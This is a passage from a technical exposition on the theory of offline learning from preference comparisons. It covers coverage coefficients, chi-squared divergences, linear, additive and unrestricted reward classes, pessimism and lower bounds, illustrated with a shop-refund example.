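Take φ = (accurate, polite), so that r = a·accurate + b·polite. The mean features are (1/3, 1/3) in the original data and (1, 1) under the target policy, so u = (2/3, 2/3). As before, two draws from the data differ in each trait with probability 4/9. In two-ninths of pairs, a right-and-curt reply meets a wrong-and-courteous one, and the two features change in opposite directions. Therefore

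Σ = [4/9, −2/9; −2/9, 4/9] and Σ^(−1)u = (3, 3).

This gives C² = (2/3)·3 + (2/3)·3 = 4, so C = 2, and the restricted chi-squared divergence is 2C² = 8. These values are the same as for the earlier class of a few candidates, so allowing every possible pair of weights has not weakened the coverage of the unseen reply.

The vector (3, 3) also gives the direction of the worst error, which is a multiple of accurate + polite. With C = 2, a pairwise error of 0.05 leads to a loss of at most 0.10 in value, and a candidate that sets both weights 0.075 too low reaches that limit. If one weight is too high and the other too low by the same amount, the errors cancel on the target.

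For comparison, the right-and-curt reply makes up a third of the data and has C = 1. The reply that nobody has seen has C = 2, and C keeps growing for replies farther from the data. If the shop scored politeness from 0 to 10 but its data contained only 0s and 1s, an accurate reply with a politeness of 10 would have C of about 17.

A single training step on one pair of replies can also change the reward of another reply. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) finds that, when a reward model's features are fixed, a step changes the reward of a reply τ only through that reply's features, in proportion to ⟨φ(τ), φ(preferred) − φ(rejected)⟩. A label that prefers the right-and-curt reply to the wrong-and-curt one therefore raises the rewards of the right-and-curt and right-and-courteous replies by the same amount.

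### Comparison with the full divergence

Linearity can help a lot even when the data have no gaps. Suppose the only feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on 0 in the data and on 3 under the target policy. The full chi-squared divergence is e⁹ − 1, or about 8,100, while the restricted divergence for linear rewards is only 3² = 9. The corresponding values of C are about 64 and 2.1. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) also uses two normal distributions with equal variances, to show that the density ratio can be unbounded while the chi-squared divergence is finite.

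*Minimax-Optimal Off-Policy Evaluation with Linear Function Approximation* (Duan and Wang, 2020) estimates the value of a new policy from past records with observed rewards. It proves an upper bound on the error and a nearly matching lower bound. Both depend on the restricted divergence, which therefore reflects a real statistical limit for linear functions.

### Why the learner subtracts a reference vector

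Zhu and colleagues subtract a fixed vector v, which plays the role of E_ν[φ] above, from every response's features. They explain why this is needed using one prompt and two actions with features (1,1) and (1,0). Both actions have the same first feature, so comparing them gives no information about that feature's weight, but the weight also doesn't affect which action is better.

The only feature difference is (0,1), so Σ = [0, 0; 0, 1]. Zhu and colleagues add a small number λ to each diagonal entry to make the matrix invertible. Without a reference vector, the squared length of the first action's features is 1/λ + 1/(1 + λ), which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. At λ = 0.01, the length is about 10. Subtracting the reference vector v = (1,0) leaves (0,1), whose length is at most 1.

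Subtracting v doesn't change the ranking of responses under any given weights, but it does change the uncertainty of each rating, which a pessimistic learner acts on. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

Some goals depend on the absolute level of reward, which comparisons do not determine. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) studies a policy that must give a protected group at least a minimum average reward. Whether the policy meets that minimum can depend on constants in the reward that comparisons cannot detect. The developer must therefore either calibrate the reward scale with outside information or require an improvement over a reference policy, since comparisons can measure that improvement.

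### Maximum likelihood without pessimism

For linear rewards, pessimism has a simple formula. Zhu and colleagues fit weights θ̂ by maximum likelihood and draw an ellipsoid around them that contains θ* with high probability. Its size is f, which shrinks roughly like κ · sqrt((d + log(1/δ))/N), where κ is the steepness factor from the general bound and N is the number of comparisons. A policy's lowest value over the ellipsoid is

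⟨θ̂, u⟩ − f · sqrt(uᵀΣ^(−1)u),

where u is now that policy's own feature gap from the reference, and the average in Σ runs over the dataset (with λ added where necessary). The penalty is thus f times the policy's linear coverage coefficient. A learner can compute it without searching through the candidate rewards.

Zhu and colleagues show what happens without the penalty in a problem with one prompt and four actions. The true weights are −1 and 0.1. (The table leaves out a third feature, which is zero for every action.)

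| Action | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | (1,1) | −0.9 |
| a2 | (1,0) | −1 |
| a3 | (0,0) | 0 |
| a4 | (0,1) | 0.1 |

The dataset has N − 1 comparisons of a1 with a2 and one comparison of a2 with a3. The best action, a4, never appears. But a4 differs from a3 exactly as a1 differs from a2, so the comparisons of a1 with a2 measure how much better a4 is than a3. With a3 as the reference, the coverage coefficient of a4 is sqrt(N/(N − 1)), which is close to 1 unless N is small.

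The problem is the first weight, because only the single comparison of a2 with a3 gives direct evidence about it. The worse action, a2, wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or about 27%. When it does, maximum likelihood makes the first weight positive, which puts a1 above a4 and a2 above a3. The policy that follows the fitted reward then picks a1 or a2 and loses at least one point. Its expected loss is therefore at least 0.1 for every N above one. The published proof treats N above 500, but the bound also holds for smaller datasets. In those, the first weight can be negative even when a2 wins, but only if a1 wins an unusually large share of its comparisons with a2, which happens with probability at most about 2%.

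Collecting more data of the same kind does not help, since every new comparison is between a1 and a2, but pessimism does. Only one comparison in N varies the first feature, so the coverage coefficients of a1 and a2 are about √N. The penalty on each is its coefficient times f. Since f shrinks like 1/√N, these penalties do not go to zero as N grows, while the penalty on a4 does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the pessimistic policy loses at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√N.

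The example is artificial in that a2 and a3 are compared only once. Still, a large preference dataset may well contain features that vary in only a few pairs, and a greedy policy uses their fitted weights as if they were exact.

### A matching lower bound

The dependence on coverage is not an artefact of the method. Zhu and colleagues consider all problems in which the linear coefficient of the best policy is at most Λ. They prove that, for more than six features, Λ of at least 2 and enough comparisons, every learner has a worst-case loss of at least a constant times

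Λ · sqrt(d/N).

The pessimistic method achieves the same rate up to constant factors, if κ counts as a constant.

The construction shows where each factor comes from. It has d/3 prompts with three responses each. At every prompt, the first response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second, and the learner has to work out which. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons involve the first response, so each prompt gets about 6N/(dΛ²) of them. With that many noisy labels, the learner will often guess wrong if the gap between the two responses is much smaller than Λ · sqrt(d/N).

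### When every response has positive probability

A dataset can include every possible response and still provide poor coverage. Suppose the shop's agents are usually either good at their job or bad at it. Right-and-courteous and wrong-and-curt replies each make up 49.5% of the data, and the two mixed kinds make up 0.5% each. Then

Σ = [0.50, 0.49; 0.49, 0.50].

Each eigenvalue of Σ is the average squared difference between compared responses along the corresponding eigenvector. Here the eigenvalue is 0.99 along accurate + polite and 0.01 along accurate − polite. The comparisons therefore show clearly that customers like replies that are both accurate and polite, but give little information about which of the two traits they like.

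If the target policy always sends the right-and-courteous reply, u = (0.5, 0.5) and C is about 0.7. If it always sends the right-and-curt reply, u = (0.5, −0.5) and C is about 7.1. The second target needs 99 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. Linearity helps only modestly here, since a class containing every function would have C of about 10. If the shop could still commission comparisons, Zhu and colleagues would advise choosing pairs whose feature difference the existing data cover worst, such as right-and-curt against wrong-and-courteous.

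Latham and Moharrami make the same distinction. They assume that every response has positive probability, but point out that small eigenvalues can still make the guarantees weak. Their simplest error bound divides by the square root of the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min. Their sharper bound, for a particular policy, uses the full matrix. In the example, the simple approach would give both targets a coefficient of |u|/sqrt(λ_min), or 7.1, which is ten times too high for the right-and-courteous reply.

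Small eigenvalues are hard to avoid when there are many features. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (Cho and Sun, 2026) requires at least (32L²/λ_min) · log(d/ρ) comparisons, where d is the number of features, L is the maximum length of a feature vector and ρ is the allowed probability of failure. If L = 1 and the compared responses are independent, the eigenvalues of Σ add up to at most 2, so the smallest is at most 2/d. With 1,000 features and a 5% probability of failure, the requirement is about 158,000 comparisons even if all the eigenvalues are equal, and ten times that if the smallest is a tenth as large. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and Cho and Sun trained on 32,000 pairs in their language-model experiment.

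In practice the eigenvalues are unlikely to be equal. *Joint Reward Modeling* (2026) reports the effective rank of the features inside visual reward models, which is roughly the number of directions that carry much of the variation. The effective rank was about 47 for a model trained only to rank outputs and about 92 for one that also learned from written explanations. These figures describe the features of individual inputs, not the differences between compared inputs, so they are only indirect evidence about Σ.

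Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, argue that full coverage is unrealistic because prompts are not diverse enough, so feature vectors usually lie near a low-dimensional surface. They assume instead that the part of any feature vector outside the observed directions shrinks like 1/n as the number of prompts, n, grows. The loss then falls like 1/√n with no explicit dependence on d, though the constant still depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest positive one. Their learner observes true rewards instead of comparisons.

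### Frozen encoders and the assumption of linearity

For language models, φ usually comes from a neural network. The developer removes the last layer of a pretrained model, freezes the rest (the encoder), and trains a single linear layer, or head, on its output. Cho and Sun use this design and assume that the true reward is exactly linear in the frozen features. One computational advantage, which *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* notes for a related method, is that the search over a few hundred weights is convex when the representation is frozen, but not when the network is trained too.

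These assumptions can give fast rates. Cho and Sun use a KL penalty like that of Wu and colleagues, and without privacy protection their shortfall shrinks like d/N instead of sqrt(d/N). But they also assume a bounded density ratio for every policy the learner might choose, which is much stricter than covering feature directions. Their synthetic experiments generate rewards from a linear formula, so the results support the predicted rates but don't test whether real preferences are linear in an encoder's features.

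Latham and Moharrami state that fitting a linear head to a frozen encoder does not by itself establish realizability. If the true reward is not linear in the features, the resulting error may remain even as preference data accumulate. Li and colleagues warn that people could underestimate alignment errors if they apply guarantees that assume realizability in safety-critical settings without allowing for this error.

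The refund comparisons cannot determine whether the features are right. Suppose the shop keeps accuracy as the first feature but replaces politeness with a feature that equals 1 only for replies that are both polite and wrong, on the theory that courtesy matters only as consolation. The first three replies keep the same features, so the new class fits every comparison exactly as well as the old one. However, the right-and-courteous reply now has features (1,0) instead of (1,1). If accuracy and consolation are each worth one point, its predicted reward is 1, whereas the original features predict 2. The new features also lower C from 2 to 1, which means better coverage. Coverage coefficients measure how well the data determine the weights for a given set of features, so a lower value is not evidence that the features are right.

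The same problem arises when training pushes a policy's outputs into new regions of feature space. *CoRe* (2026) examines a video generator trained against a fixed reward model. In the reward head's input features, real videos span the full range of scores along one direction. The generated videos lie beyond the high-scoring end, where the reward model had no training data, and all receive high rewards. A linear reward keeps rising along such a direction however far the policy goes. If the true reward levels off or falls beyond the range of the real videos, comparisons among those videos may not show it.

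A developer who is unsure which features are right can include more of them, but this can make C infinite. For example, a class that contains both of the shop's theories of courtesy must include the accurate × polite term, which makes C infinite on the original data.

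## Rewards with no assumed structure

Adding the accurate × polite term to the linear class relaxes its assumptions about rewards. The class of all functions goes furthest, allowing each response to have any reward within the allowed range. Realizability then holds automatically, but knowing one response's reward doesn't help predict another's, so comparisons give information only about the responses they contain.

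### The unrestricted chi-squared divergence

Suppose both sides of each comparison come independently from μ, which is also the reference distribution, so that C² is half the restricted chi-squared divergence. In the class of all functions every reward error is possible, and the restriction disappears:

C² = ½ χ²(π‖μ).

(If the true reward lies at the edge of the allowed range, some errors are impossible and C can be smaller.)

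The divergence equals E_π[w] − 1, the average density ratio over the target policy's responses, minus 1. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so if M is the largest density ratio,

C ≤ sqrt((M − 1)/2).

The two sides are equal when all the target policy's responses have the same ratio, for example when it always gives the same response.

Zhan and colleagues give the looser bound C ≤ √M and state that C equals √M for the class of all functions. When both responses in each comparison are drawn from μ, this equality overstates C. If the target policy matches the data exactly, √M is 1 but C is 0. If the target always gives a response that makes up 1% of the data, √M is 10 but C is about 7.

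C can equal √M if the second response in every pair is instead the same fixed baseline, which is also the reference. For a target policy that never gives the baseline, C is then the square root of the target's average density ratio, which equals √M when the target always gives the same response. If that response makes up 1% of the first side, it appears in 1% of the pairs, and C is 10. When both sides vary, the response can appear on either side, so nearly 2% of the pairs compare it with something else.

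When comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, C² is half the average of the prompts' chi-squared divergences. C is infinite if, for even one prompt with positive probability, the target policy sometimes gives a response missing from the data.

The size of the class is also a problem. The class of all functions on K responses is a linear class with one indicator feature per response, so the term log N_G in FREEHAND's bound is roughly proportional to K. Language models have far more possible responses than anyone could compare, so the bound is useless for them unless C is zero or extremely small. Evaluating one fixed policy from observed rewards is easier. For a table with a separate value for every state and action, Duan and Wang prove an error bound whose main term depends on the ordinary chi-squared divergence. The number of table entries affects only a remainder that shrinks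 like 1/N.

### The refund example without linearity

The right-and-courteous reply never appears in the original refund data, so C is infinite for the class of all functions. The next table shows how C changes as the shop includes more of that reply in its data and divides the rest equally among the other three replies. The target policy still always sends the right-and-courteous reply.

| Share of the data | Density ratio | C for all functions | C for linear rewards |
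|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | infinite | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 100 | 7.0 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

At 1%, the divergence is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99, so C = √49.5, or about 7.0, compared with about 1.9 for the linear class. The number of comparisons needed grows with C², so dropping the linearity assumption multiplies that number by 13.5. The larger log N_G increases it further.

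Out of 10,000 comparisons, about 198 are between the right-and-courteous reply and a different one. A learner that doesn't assume a linear reward can use only these to estimate how that reply's reward differs from the others, while one that assumes linearity can also use the roughly 6,500 comparisons between two different replies from the other three.

One extra weight is enough to remove all the structure. Consider the class

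r = a·accurate + b·polite + c·(accurate × polite).

Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, so we can set the reward of the wrong-and-curt reply to zero. Then a is the reward of the right-and-curt reply, b is the reward of the wrong-and-courteous reply, and c is the reward of the right-and-courteous reply minus a + b. If the four rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 0.5, then c = −1.5. Any four rewards fit this formula, so the class has the same C as the class of all functions.

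When 1% of the data is on the right-and-courteous reply, adding the interaction term raises C from 1.9 to 7.0. The worst candidate has the correct values of a and b but too low a value of c, and its error appears only in comparisons that include that reply.

This happens so quickly because there are only four kinds of reply. Ten yes-or-no traits would give 1,024 kinds, and a reward with no assumed structure would need 1,023 weights. The ten traits and their 45 pairwise interactions account for only 55 of them.

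### A lower bound for every algorithm

A cleverer algorithm cannot remove the dependence on the density ratio. Zhan and colleagues consider all problems in which the largest trajectory density ratio is at most M, with no restriction on the rewards beyond a fixed range. They prove that, for a suitable choice of comparison data, every learner has a worst-case expected shortfall of at least a constant times

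min{M − 1, sqrt((M − 1)/N)}.

C denotes this ratio. The formula needs a cap when M is large and N is smaller than M, because its value can then exceed 1, the full range of rewards in the paper's construction. In that case, the proof gives a constant lower bound.

For M ≥ 2, the construction has two trajectories that differ in every action. The rare one makes up 1/M of the data on each side, and the common one makes up the rest. There are two possible reward functions. The rare trajectory is worth 1/2 + x under the first and 1/2 − x under the second, and every other trajectory is worth 1/2 under both.

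A learner that picks the rare trajectory with probability q loses (1 − q)x on average if the first reward is true and qx if the second is true. These losses add up to x, so the learner can't make both small unless it can tell from the labels which reward is true.

The labels contain little information about which reward is the true one, because only comparisons of the rare trajectory with the common one are informative, and these make up less than 2/M of the total. In such a comparison, the rare trajectory wins with probability σ(x) under the first reward and σ(−x) under the second. The KL divergence between these two label distributions is at most x²/2, so the divergence for the whole dataset is at most Nx²/M. Setting x = sqrt(M/N) keeps this at or below 1. Le Cam's method, a standard way to derive a lower bound from the difficulty of telling two hypotheses apart, then gives an expected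 loss of at least x/(4e), or about 0.09·sqrt(M/N), under one of the two rewards.

If M = 100 and N = 10,000, then x = 0.1 and about 198 comparisons are informative. The rare trajectory should win about 104 of them under the first reward and 94 under the second, but chance alone moves this count by about 7 in either direction. A learner that picks the trajectory with more wins will be wrong about a quarter of the time.

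No learning rule can avoid this, because it relies only on labels that would look much the same under either reward. A pessimistic learner would tend to avoid the rare trajectory, which is a mistake if the first reward is true. More computation or a larger network would not add informative labels.

For M between 1 and 2, the construction adds a second starting state in which every trajectory is worth 1/2 under both rewards, so no choice there can lose anything. The uncertain choice arises in only a fraction M − 1 of episodes, so the loss goes to zero as M approaches 1. The bound sqrt((M − 1)/2) on C also goes to zero, whereas √M goes to 1. The sharper formula therefore matches the lower bound's dependence on M, although FREEHAND's guarantee still has the extra factors κ and log N_G.

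### Long responses

Density ratios can become enormous for long responses. A language model's probability of a response is the product of its probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word) given the tokens before it, so the density ratio of a response is a product of per-token ratios. The ratio for a trajectory is likewise a product of per-step ratios, because the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel. If the target policy makes every token 10% more likely than the data distribution does, the ratio is about 14,000 after 100 tokens and about 5 × 10²⁰ after 500.

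The average ratio can be far smaller than the maximum. Suppose each step has two actions, with probabilities of 50% each under the data distribution and 60% and 40% under the target policy. The ratios are then 1.2 and 0.8, and their average under the target policy is 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 1.04. If the steps are independent, the maximum and average for a whole trajectory are the products of the per-step values. After 100 steps, the maximum is 1.2¹⁰⁰, or about 83 million, while the average is 1.04¹⁰⁰, or about 50. The upper bound on C based on the maximum is about 6,400, but the actual value of C is about 5.

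The maximum is so large because of the sequence that takes the first action 100 times in a row. The target policy produces that sequence with probability 0.6¹⁰⁰, about 6 in 10²³, so it hardly affects the average. The gap between the two measures can be infinite, as in the earlier example of two normal distributions.

Averaging only delays the growth of C, which reaches about 12,800 at 500 steps in this example. It doesn't help at all when the target policy always takes the first action, because that policy's single sequence has a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ after 100 steps. Averaging helps only when the target policy is random and its largest ratios are on sequences it rarely produces.

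The same growth affects importance sampling, which estimates a new policy's value by weighting each recorded outcome by its density ratio. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2022) note in *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Off-Policy Evaluation on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep Networks* that the method's variance grows exponentially with the number of steps in the worst case. They instead fit value functions and measure coverage with a restricted divergence.

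Per-step ratios can be small even when the ratio for the whole trajectory is very large. If the target's action has probability 1/2 under the data distribution at each of 20 steps, no per-step ratio exceeds 2, but the trajectory ratio is about a million. A bounded per-step ratio does not guarantee a finite trajectory ratio, and it is not enough for learning from comparisons of whole trajectories.

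A KL penalty can stop the growth. If total reward stays between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues' limit of e^η holds for the ratio between the penalized optimal policy and the starting policy over the whole response, regardless of its length. The data must still cover the starting policy.

### Reward-model error without a reward class

A recent analysis uses the full divergence to study what happens when a trained policy moves away from its reward model's data. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the difference between the policy's average reward under the learned model and under the true reward by

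sqrt(1 + χ²(D_policy‖D_train)) × root-mean-square error on the training data.

D_train is the distribution of prompts and responses used to train the reward model, and D_policy is the distribution of prompts the policy receives and responses it generates. The coefficient contains 1 + χ², whereas C² contains ½ χ², because the error is in the reward itself rather than in a reward difference. The full bound also includes terms for the finite number of prompts and sampled responses used in evaluation, and for a common shortcut in computing the KL penalty.

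Tang and colleagues also bound the coefficient by the product of a prompt factor and a policy factor. Suppose refund questions make up 10% of the labelled prompts but 40% of the prompts after release, and the mix of questions within the refund and non-refund groups stays the same. Then the prompt factor is √2. The policy factor comes from the worst prompt, so one badly covered question can make it large even if people rarely ask it. Separating the factors can help a developer decide whether to collect labels on new prompts or on new responses to old ones.

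The bound applies to any reward model, including a neural network, and doesn't require realizability. But the coefficient is the same whether the model's errors are linear in two traits or arbitrary. If the shop's policy always sends the right-and-courteous reply, which makes up 1% of the data, the coefficient is √100 = 10. Allowing only errors that are linear in the two traits, plus a constant, would reduce it to about 2.9. With a training error of 0.05, this would lower the bound on the error in the policy's value from 0.5 to 0.14. The analysis also assumes that D_train covers every response the policy produces. If the reply is missing from the data, the analysis gives no guarantee, even when rewards are linear.

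The training error is also hard to measure. As Tang and colleagues acknowledge, it usually can't be determined from preference labels because it depends on the unknown true reward.

### Classes with a few candidates

A finite class can have good coverage even when the data and the target policy have no responses in common. Suppose the shop is sure that one of two theories about its customers is right. Under theory A, courtesy matters only when the answer is correct. Under theory B, courtesy is all that matters.

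| Reply | Reward under A | Reward under B | Error of B if A is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong and curt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right and curt | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong and courteous | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Right and courteous | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The original data contain the first three replies in equal shares, and the target policy always sends the fourth. If A is true, B's error has mean 0 and variance 2/3 on the data and equals 2 on the target. So C² = ½ × 2²/(2/3) = 3, and C is about 1.7, which is lower than the value of 2 for linear rewards, even though A contains an interaction and the density ratio is infinite.

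The comparisons identify the correct theory, which determines the reward of the unseen reply. Once the bound ε_N on the data error falls below B's error of about 1.15, the confidence set contains only A, and the shortfall is zero. The error modulus has the same sudden drop, whereas a bound of the form C·ε_N decreases only in proportion to ε_N.

Coverage is good here because of which theories are on the list, not because the list is short. If A is true, adding a third theory that matches A on the first three replies but undervalues the fourth makes C infinite, as in the earlier examples. The class in the lower-bound construction has only two reward functions, yet if the first is true, C is as large as for the class of all functions, because the two differ only on the rare trajectory. For a finite class, C is finite exactly when the data can reveal an error in every candidate that undervalues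 the target policy relative to the reference.

Assuming a finite class therefore helps with coverage only if the coverage measure depends on which candidates are in the class. The offline guarantee of Wu and colleagues assumes a finite class, but it measures coverage by the largest density ratio over pairs of responses. Suppose the starting policy gives the four replies equally often, and the right-and-courteous reply makes up 1% of the data on each side of the comparisons. The ratio for that reply is 25, so the largest ratio for a pair is 25² = 625. This is the ratio for comparing the reply with itself, which gives no information about rewards. The largest ratio would be 625 for any set of candidates, including A and B alone.

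## Rewards that are sums over traits or steps

Many scoring rules fall between the linear class and the class of all functions. A teacher may grade an essay by adding marks for argument, evidence and style, and each mark may depend on its own aspect of the essay in a complicated way. In a game, each move may add something to the score. Rewards of this kind have the form

r(τ) = r₁(part 1) + ... + r_k(part k),

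where each r_h can be any function of its part. The parts may be traits of a response or steps of a trajectory. The difference between two such rewards is another sum over the same parts, so every reward error is also a sum, g = g₁ + ... + g_k.

In an additive class, the reward can depend on each part in any way, but the parts cannot interact. For the two yes-or-no traits in the refund example, this class is the same as the linear class. If the shop grades politeness from 0 to 10, the additive class is larger than the linear class, because the reward can rise with politeness up to a grade of 7 and then fall.

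The parts of a target policy may each appear in the data even if their combination never does. How well the data cover such a policy depends on how the parts occur together in the data.

### Independent parts

Suppose both sides of each comparison come independently from μ, which is also the reference distribution, and that the parts are independent of one another under μ. The variance of the error is then the sum of the parts' variances:

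Var_μ g = Var_μ g₁ + ... + Var_μ g_k.

Let χ²_h be the ordinary chi-squared divergence between the target policy's distribution of part h and the data's distribution of that part. The variational formula bounds each part's contribution to the numerator:

|E_π g_h − E_μ g_h| ≤ sqrt(χ²_h · Var_μ g_h).

Adding these bounds and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

(E_π g − E_μ g)² ≤ (χ²₁ + ... + χ²_k) · Var_μ g.

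The two sides are equal when each g_h is the density ratio of its own part. The restricted chi-squared divergence is therefore the sum of the parts' divergences, and

C² = ½ (χ²₁ + ... + χ²_k).

The target policy's parts don't have to be independent, because the numerator depends only on each part's marginal distribution. If they are independent, the full divergence satisfies 1 + χ² = (1 + χ²₁) × ... × (1 + χ²_k), and additivity replaces this product with a sum.

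Suppose a task has ten steps and two actions per step. Each action appears in the data half the time, independently at each step, and the target policy always picks the first action. The density ratio at each step is 2, so each step has a divergence of 1. For additive rewards, C² = 10/2 = 5. For the class of all functions, the density ratio of the target policy's single trajectory is 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so C² = 1,023/2 = 511.5. Without additivity, the learner therefore needs about 102 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee, before adding any comparisons needed because the reward class is larger.

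A developer can also choose something in between by grouping steps into blocks and allowing any interaction within a block.

| Steps per block | Blocks | Free weights | C² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 2 | 62 | 31 |
| 10 | 1 | 1,023 | 511.5 |

Letting neighbouring steps interact in pairs requires few additional comparisons here, but letting them interact in blocks of five requires about six times as many as treating each step separately.

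Additivity reduces C more for longer tasks. In the earlier example with action probabilities of 60% and 40%, each step has a divergence of only 0.04, so additivity reduces C from about 5 to 1.4 after 100 steps, and from about 12,800 to 3.2 after 500. It does not reduce the steepness factor κ.

### Parts that occur together

Independence is a strong assumption, and the refund data violate it. No reply in the data is both accurate and polite, and the correlation between the two traits is −1/2. Each trait has a density ratio of 3 and a divergence of 2, so the restricted divergence would be 4 if the traits were independent, but it is actually 8.

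The factor of two arises because errors on the two traits partly cancel. The worst candidate underrates both traits by the same amount. In the data, a reply with one trait always lacks the other, so this error varies less than it would if the traits were independent, and the comparisons provide less information about it.

To measure this effect in general, let λ be the largest number for which

Var_μ g ≥ λ · (Var_μ g₁ + ... + Var_μ g_k)

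holds for every error the class allows. Repeating the calculation for independent parts with this inequality gives

C² ≤ (χ²₁ + ... + χ²_k) / (2λ).

For two yes-or-no traits with correlation ρ, λ is 1 − |ρ|. In the refund data, λ = 1/2, and the bound gives the exact value, C² = 4.

Positive correlation between traits can improve or worsen coverage, depending on the target. In the earlier example of agents who are mostly good or bad at everything, the correlation is 0.98. C² would be 1 for either target if the traits were independent, but it is about 0.5 for the right-and-courteous reply and 50 for the right-and-curt one.

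### Extrapolating from separate traits

The same issue arises in ordinary prediction when a model is trained on one distribution of inputs and used on another. Dong and Ma (2022), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, study shifts in which the distribution of each feature changes little but the joint distribution may change a lot. They consider models of the form f(x) = Σ f_i(x_i), where each f_i is an arbitrary function of a single feature or a group of features. They prove that these models can extrapolate to such distributions if the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, which roughly means that no combination of features is almost constant. Dong and Ma believe this is the first such result to go beyond both linear models and bounded density ratios, though they describe their assumptions as stylized.

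A short calculation shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose the density ratio of each part is at most B, and shift each g_i so that it averages zero on the data. (Comparisons cannot detect the constants this removes.) Then

E_π[g²] ≤ k · Σ E_π[g_i²] ≤ kB · Σ E_μ[g_i²] ≤ (kB/λ) · E_μ[g²].

The middle step follows from the condition on the separate distributions and the last step from the condition on dependence, without using the joint density ratio.

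Suppose the parts are the length of an answer and the number of sources it cites, both rescaled to a standard normal distribution. In the data, their correlation is 0.9, so longer answers tend to cite more sources. Under the target policy, the correlation is −0.9, so longer answers tend to cite fewer, but each feature on its own has the same distribution as in the data. The full chi-squared divergence is infinite. For two jointly normal features, transforming each one separately cannot strengthen their correlation, so λ = 0.1 and the bound on the ratio of squared errors is 2 × 1/0.1 = 20. The actual worst case is 19, which occurs when the error is proportional to rescaled length minus rescaled number of sources.

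The coefficient C is zero in this example, because each part has the same average error on the target as on the data. A pessimistic learner can therefore match the target policy, but this is a weak result because the target has the same expected reward as the data under every additive reward. The covariance condition matters for a learner that has to be accurate on individual answers, such as a greedy one.

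A well-conditioned covariance matrix of the raw features does not guarantee that λ is positive in general. Suppose a reply's tone is −1 (rude), 0 (neutral) or 1 (warm), each a third of the time, and that rude and warm replies always contain an exclamation mark while neutral ones never do. Tone and exclamation marks are then uncorrelated, but the additive error tone² − exclamation is zero on every reply in the data and 1 on a warm reply without an exclamation mark, so λ = 0. The raw covariance does not detect this because it measures only linear relationships. Giving each tone its own yes-or-no feature would make the problem visible, since the exclamation feature would then be the sum of the rude and warm features.

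Additivity is also essential. Dong and Ma point out that even two-layer neural networks cannot be guaranteed to extrapolate beyond the training data without further assumptions about the shift. In the refund example, a single hidden unit is enough for extrapolation to fail. It can compute max(0, accurate + polite − 1), which is zero on the first three replies and 1 on the fourth.

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) cite Dong and Ma in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* but use a different kind of structure, models with latent (unobserved) variables. In their theory, whether extrapolation is possible depends on the smoothness of the surface on which the data lie and on the nature of the shift.

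### Step rewards that comparisons cannot separate

A trajectory divides naturally into steps, so a natural measure of coverage is the per-step density ratio. This is the target policy's probability of being in a given state and taking a given action at step h, divided by the same probability in the data. Let M_step be the largest value of this ratio over all steps, states and actions. Theorists commonly use M_step to measure coverage when learners observe a reward at every step. In the ten-step task, M_step is 2.

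Zhan and colleagues prove that a small M_step is not enough for learning from comparisons of whole trajectories, even if the true reward is a sum over steps. For any limit M > 1 on the per-step ratio and any task of at least two steps, they find comparison data for which every learner has a worst-case expected shortfall of at least a constant times

min{M − 1, 1}.

The number of comparisons does not appear in this bound, so more data of the same kind cannot reduce the shortfall to zero.

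For M of at least 2, their example has one state and two actions. Every trajectory in the data takes the second action exactly once, at one of the last two steps, and the first action at every other step. Only the last two steps earn any reward. Reward A gives one point for each first action at those steps, and reward B gives one point for each second action. With M = 2, the data and rewards are as follows:

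| Last two actions | Share of the data | Total under A | Total under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, second | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Second, first | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| First, first | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Second, second | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every trajectory in the data is worth one point under either reward, so every comparison is a coin flip and the labels carry no information about which reward is true. Any policy's expected totals under A and B add up to 2. The best possible total is 2 under each reward, so the policy's expected losses also add up to 2, and under one of the rewards the learner loses at least one point on average.

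Each action appears half the time at each of the last two steps. With these frequencies, C² would be 1 if the steps were independent, but their correlation is −1, so λ = 0. The error A − B is zero on the data and 2 on the trajectory that is best under A, so C is infinite.

A learner that saw the reward at each step could tell A from B after one trajectory. Zhan and colleagues therefore present the theorem as the first proof that offline learning is harder from trajectory comparisons than from step rewards. They conclude that a guarantee based on per-step ratios would need further assumptions, such as assumptions about the reward structure. But the rewards in their example already have a simple structure, and the difficulty comes from how the data combine the actions.

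### The change-of-trajectory-measure lemma

A later result appears to contradict this theorem. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare process supervision, in which the learner sees a reward for each step, with outcome supervision, in which it sees only the total. They prove that outcome supervision needs more data only by a factor that is polynomial in the number of steps, H. Their main tool is the change-of-trajectory-measure lemma:

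E_π[g(τ)²] ≤ c · H³ · M_step · E_μ[g(τ)²].

Here g is any sum of functions of the state and action at each step, and c is a constant. So if the error in trajectory totals is small on the data, it is also fairly small under the target policy, even if that policy's trajectories are extremely rare in the data.

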